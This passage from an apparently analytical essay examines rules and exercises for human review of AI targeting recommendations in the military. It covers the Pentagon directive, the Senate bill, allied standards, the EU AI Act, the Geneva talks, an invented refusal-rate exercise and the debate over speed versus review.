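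The directive's more concrete provisions require consoles to show the system's status and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have had the right training. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the engagement or prompt the operator for input. But the directive does not guarantee operators a minimum time to decide or a second source of evidence, and it does not protect those who refuse.

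The directive also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons, but it exempts supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, a description that fits Patriot and Aegis. The deputy secretary can waive the review for other weapons in urgent cases. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* addresses notification of such waivers.

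For systems such as Maven, the main weakness is the directive's scope. The directive covers target identification and ranking when a weapon system performs them, as Patriot does, but it excludes systems that are not weapons, so software that nominates targets for other units to attack seems to fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should also cover software that directs weapons, because strike decisions are increasingly made there. But CSIS's proposed definition would count software as an autonomous weapon only if it could select and engage targets without further human intervention. Maven would apparently still not qualify as long as a person approved each strike, however quickly.

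In a memorandum on 5 June 2026, the president gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. The memorandum requires AI that people can monitor and correct, but it also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego published a letter warning against any revision that would limit operators' ability to exercise judgement.

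Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) goes further and concludes that the Pentagon's January strategy memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. That reads too much into the memo, since the president later ordered an update to the directive, which implies that the directive is still in force.

Congress may fill some of the gaps. Liang reports that the Senate committee's defence bill would require a way to intervene in or end an engagement, fail-safe manual control, and adequate monitoring data for the people in charge. According to NOTUS, it would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This ban would cover decision support, but the bill does not define what that judgement would involve.

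Britain's main policy, Joint Service Publication 936 (2024), covers AI across the armed forces, including decision support. According to the article in The Cove, the British standard is "appropriate human oversight", NATO's is "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and Australia has not published one for this situation. An Australian commander using an ally's software may therefore end up applying the ally's standard. In the article's scenario, the commander has to ask the legal officer which standard applies when the 90 seconds have already started.

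### International texts and the Geneva conference

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it agree that people who use military AI, or approve its use, should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. This applies to decision support as well as weapons. But the declaration is not legally binding, and a state could satisfy the training clause with a lecture. Similar teaching only partly helped the students in Skitka's experiment.

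European civilian law is more specific. The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. It also names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal consequences in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The Act excludes military uses, so a European official reviewing a machine's advice on a welfare claim can have a clearer legal right to override it than an officer reviewing a recommended target.

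| Text | Covers decision support? | What it asks for | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense directive 3000.09 | Only as part of a weapon system | Human judgement, on/off procedures, certified training | Binding within the Pentagon |
| Senate committee's defence bill | Yes, at least for planning attacks | Human judgement, means to intervene, manual control | Draft |
| British JSP 936 | Yes | Appropriate human oversight | Binding within the Ministry of Defence |
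| Political Declaration | Yes | Training against automation bias, ability to switch systems off | Voluntary |
| UN draft of December 2025 | No, autonomous weapons only | Human judgement and control, training | Draft |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but only civilian uses | Awareness of automation bias, ability to override and stop | Binding law |

The UN draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), comes from talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" throughout a weapon's life, and for training both operators and those in the chain of command. In *Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the draft's recognition that states cannot transfer responsibility to machines. Delegates argued over small changes of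 wording. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original phrase but accepted "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans would exercise the control.

The treaty's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to turn such language into law. A clear majority of states backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). But the conference works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. During the last night, the states changed "protocol" to "instrument". Because Russia objected, they also changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. They agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

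Løvold favours a treaty and blames both Russia and the United States for the result. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, agrees that the 128 parties could not settle on a specific mandate to negotiate a ban. Most of them wanted a protocol on autonomous weapons, but even that would probably not have covered software that recommends targets to a person.

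### Testing refusal in exercises

An armed force can find out whether its operators have real authority by giving them false recommendations in an exercise and counting how many they stop. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans. The false recommendations should copy known failures, such as an outdated image, an IFF reply from another aircraft, or two "independent" sources that share an origin. The organisers also need to know that all the other recommendations are sound, so that they can count wrongful refusals.

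Suppose two units each receive 400 recommendations, of which 40 are false, and have 60 seconds to stop each one. The results are invented.

| Result | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| False recommendations refused in time | 20 of 40 (50%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| False recommendations refused too late | 6 | 2 |
| Sound recommendations refused | 18 of 360 (5%) | 144 of 360 (40%) |
| Median time to refuse | 45 seconds | 20 seconds |

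Unit B makes more correct refusals than Unit A, but it refuses so many recommendations overall that it would cripple the operation. The sensitivity measure from the infantry experiments, d′, takes into account both timely refusals of false recommendations and refusals of sound ones. It is 1.64 for Unit A and 1.09 for Unit B, so Unit A is better at distinguishing false recommendations from sound ones. Unit B needs better evidence or training in how to use it, while Unit A's six late refusals suggest that it needs more time or a faster control.

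False recommendations would probably be rarer in war. If ten in every 1,000 were false and the units behaved as they did in the exercise, Unit A would stop five of them and refuse about 50 sound ones. Unit B would stop eight and refuse 396 sound ones. For each additional false recommendation it stopped, Unit B would therefore refuse about 115 more sound ones than Unit A. Unit B's approach would be worthwhile if a wrong strike killed a family and a wrongful refusal only delayed an attack on an empty warehouse, but not if the refusals let missiles through.

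The exercise can also measure pressure from superiors, which the laboratory experiments mostly left out. A senior officer could endorse half of the false recommendations before they reached the unit. If Unit A refused 14 of the 20 unendorsed recommendations but only six of the 20 endorsed ones, the difference would suggest deference to rank, since the software's advice was equally bad in both groups, and better displays would not fix that. The organisers could also cut communications halfway through, or send the named decision-maker out of the room, to see whether the default works and the deputy takes over.

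One exercise gives only a rough estimate of how often crews refuse false recommendations. If they refuse half of 40, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 65 percent. Crews may also be more suspicious when one recommendation in ten is false than they would be at a more realistic rate of one in 100. At that lower rate, a test with 40 false recommendations would need 4,000 in total, so units would have to spread it over months of routine training.

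The work also needs independent testers. Under the Senate committee's bill, the Pentagon's operational testing office would check how these systems perform in realistic conditions, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The same bill would order a study of how AI affects the skills that service members need to retain, and refusal rates from exercises would be useful evidence for that study.

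### Faster decisions, human review or fewer strikes

Those who want less human review argue that it takes time and can add mistakes. CSIS argues that people "cannot process the data volume or decision tempo" of future warfare, and that Russia is already learning from autonomous systems in Ukraine while the United States deliberates. In other fields, there is evidence that people often do worse when they override an accurate system, which supports part of this case. The case for less review is strongest in missile defence, where operators may be unable to finish a check in time.

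The argument from speed is much weaker for planned strikes. If software cuts the planning of a strike from eight hours to two minutes, adding a ten-minute check still makes the process 40 times as fast as before. The check would have to cause many wrongful refusals, or let many targets escape, to cancel that gain.

Others regard human review as a legal and moral necessity, whatever its drawbacks. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told NOTUS that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon and later co-wrote the aircraft identification experiments, told the same reporter that Congress could make a difference by writing the human role in decisions about force into law. The legal argument has a firm basis because Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify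 that the target is military, and software cannot bear that duty or stand trial for neglecting it.

But the duty does not obviously require someone to review every output. A commander who tests a system, limits it to one area and switches on its automatic mode has also made a decision and can answer for it. If an automatic system turned out to kill fewer civilians than one with human review, people who care mainly about outcomes would drop the review. Those who believe a person must weigh each decision to kill would keep it and would have to accept the additional deaths. Neither position justifies a 20-second glance, in which a person can do little to protect civilians or weigh the decision.

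A third group would rely less on review and more on limiting what the systems may do. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale. The Senate committee's bill would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Such limits do not depend on a tired operator noticing a mistake, but they are blunt, like the 2003 restriction that took Patriot largely out of the fight.

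Commanders can also limit the pace of strikes. Ten reviewers who each work ten hours a day and spend 15 minutes on each target can check 400 targets a day. If the software nominates 1,000, the commander can find 15 more reviewers, strike no more than 400, or accept that 600 will not get a proper check. Striking fewer targets on the first day of a war may leave the enemy with missiles that kill people on the second. But without a cap or the extra reviewers, the right to refuse does little for the unchecked targets, because nobody has had time to find a reason to refuse them.
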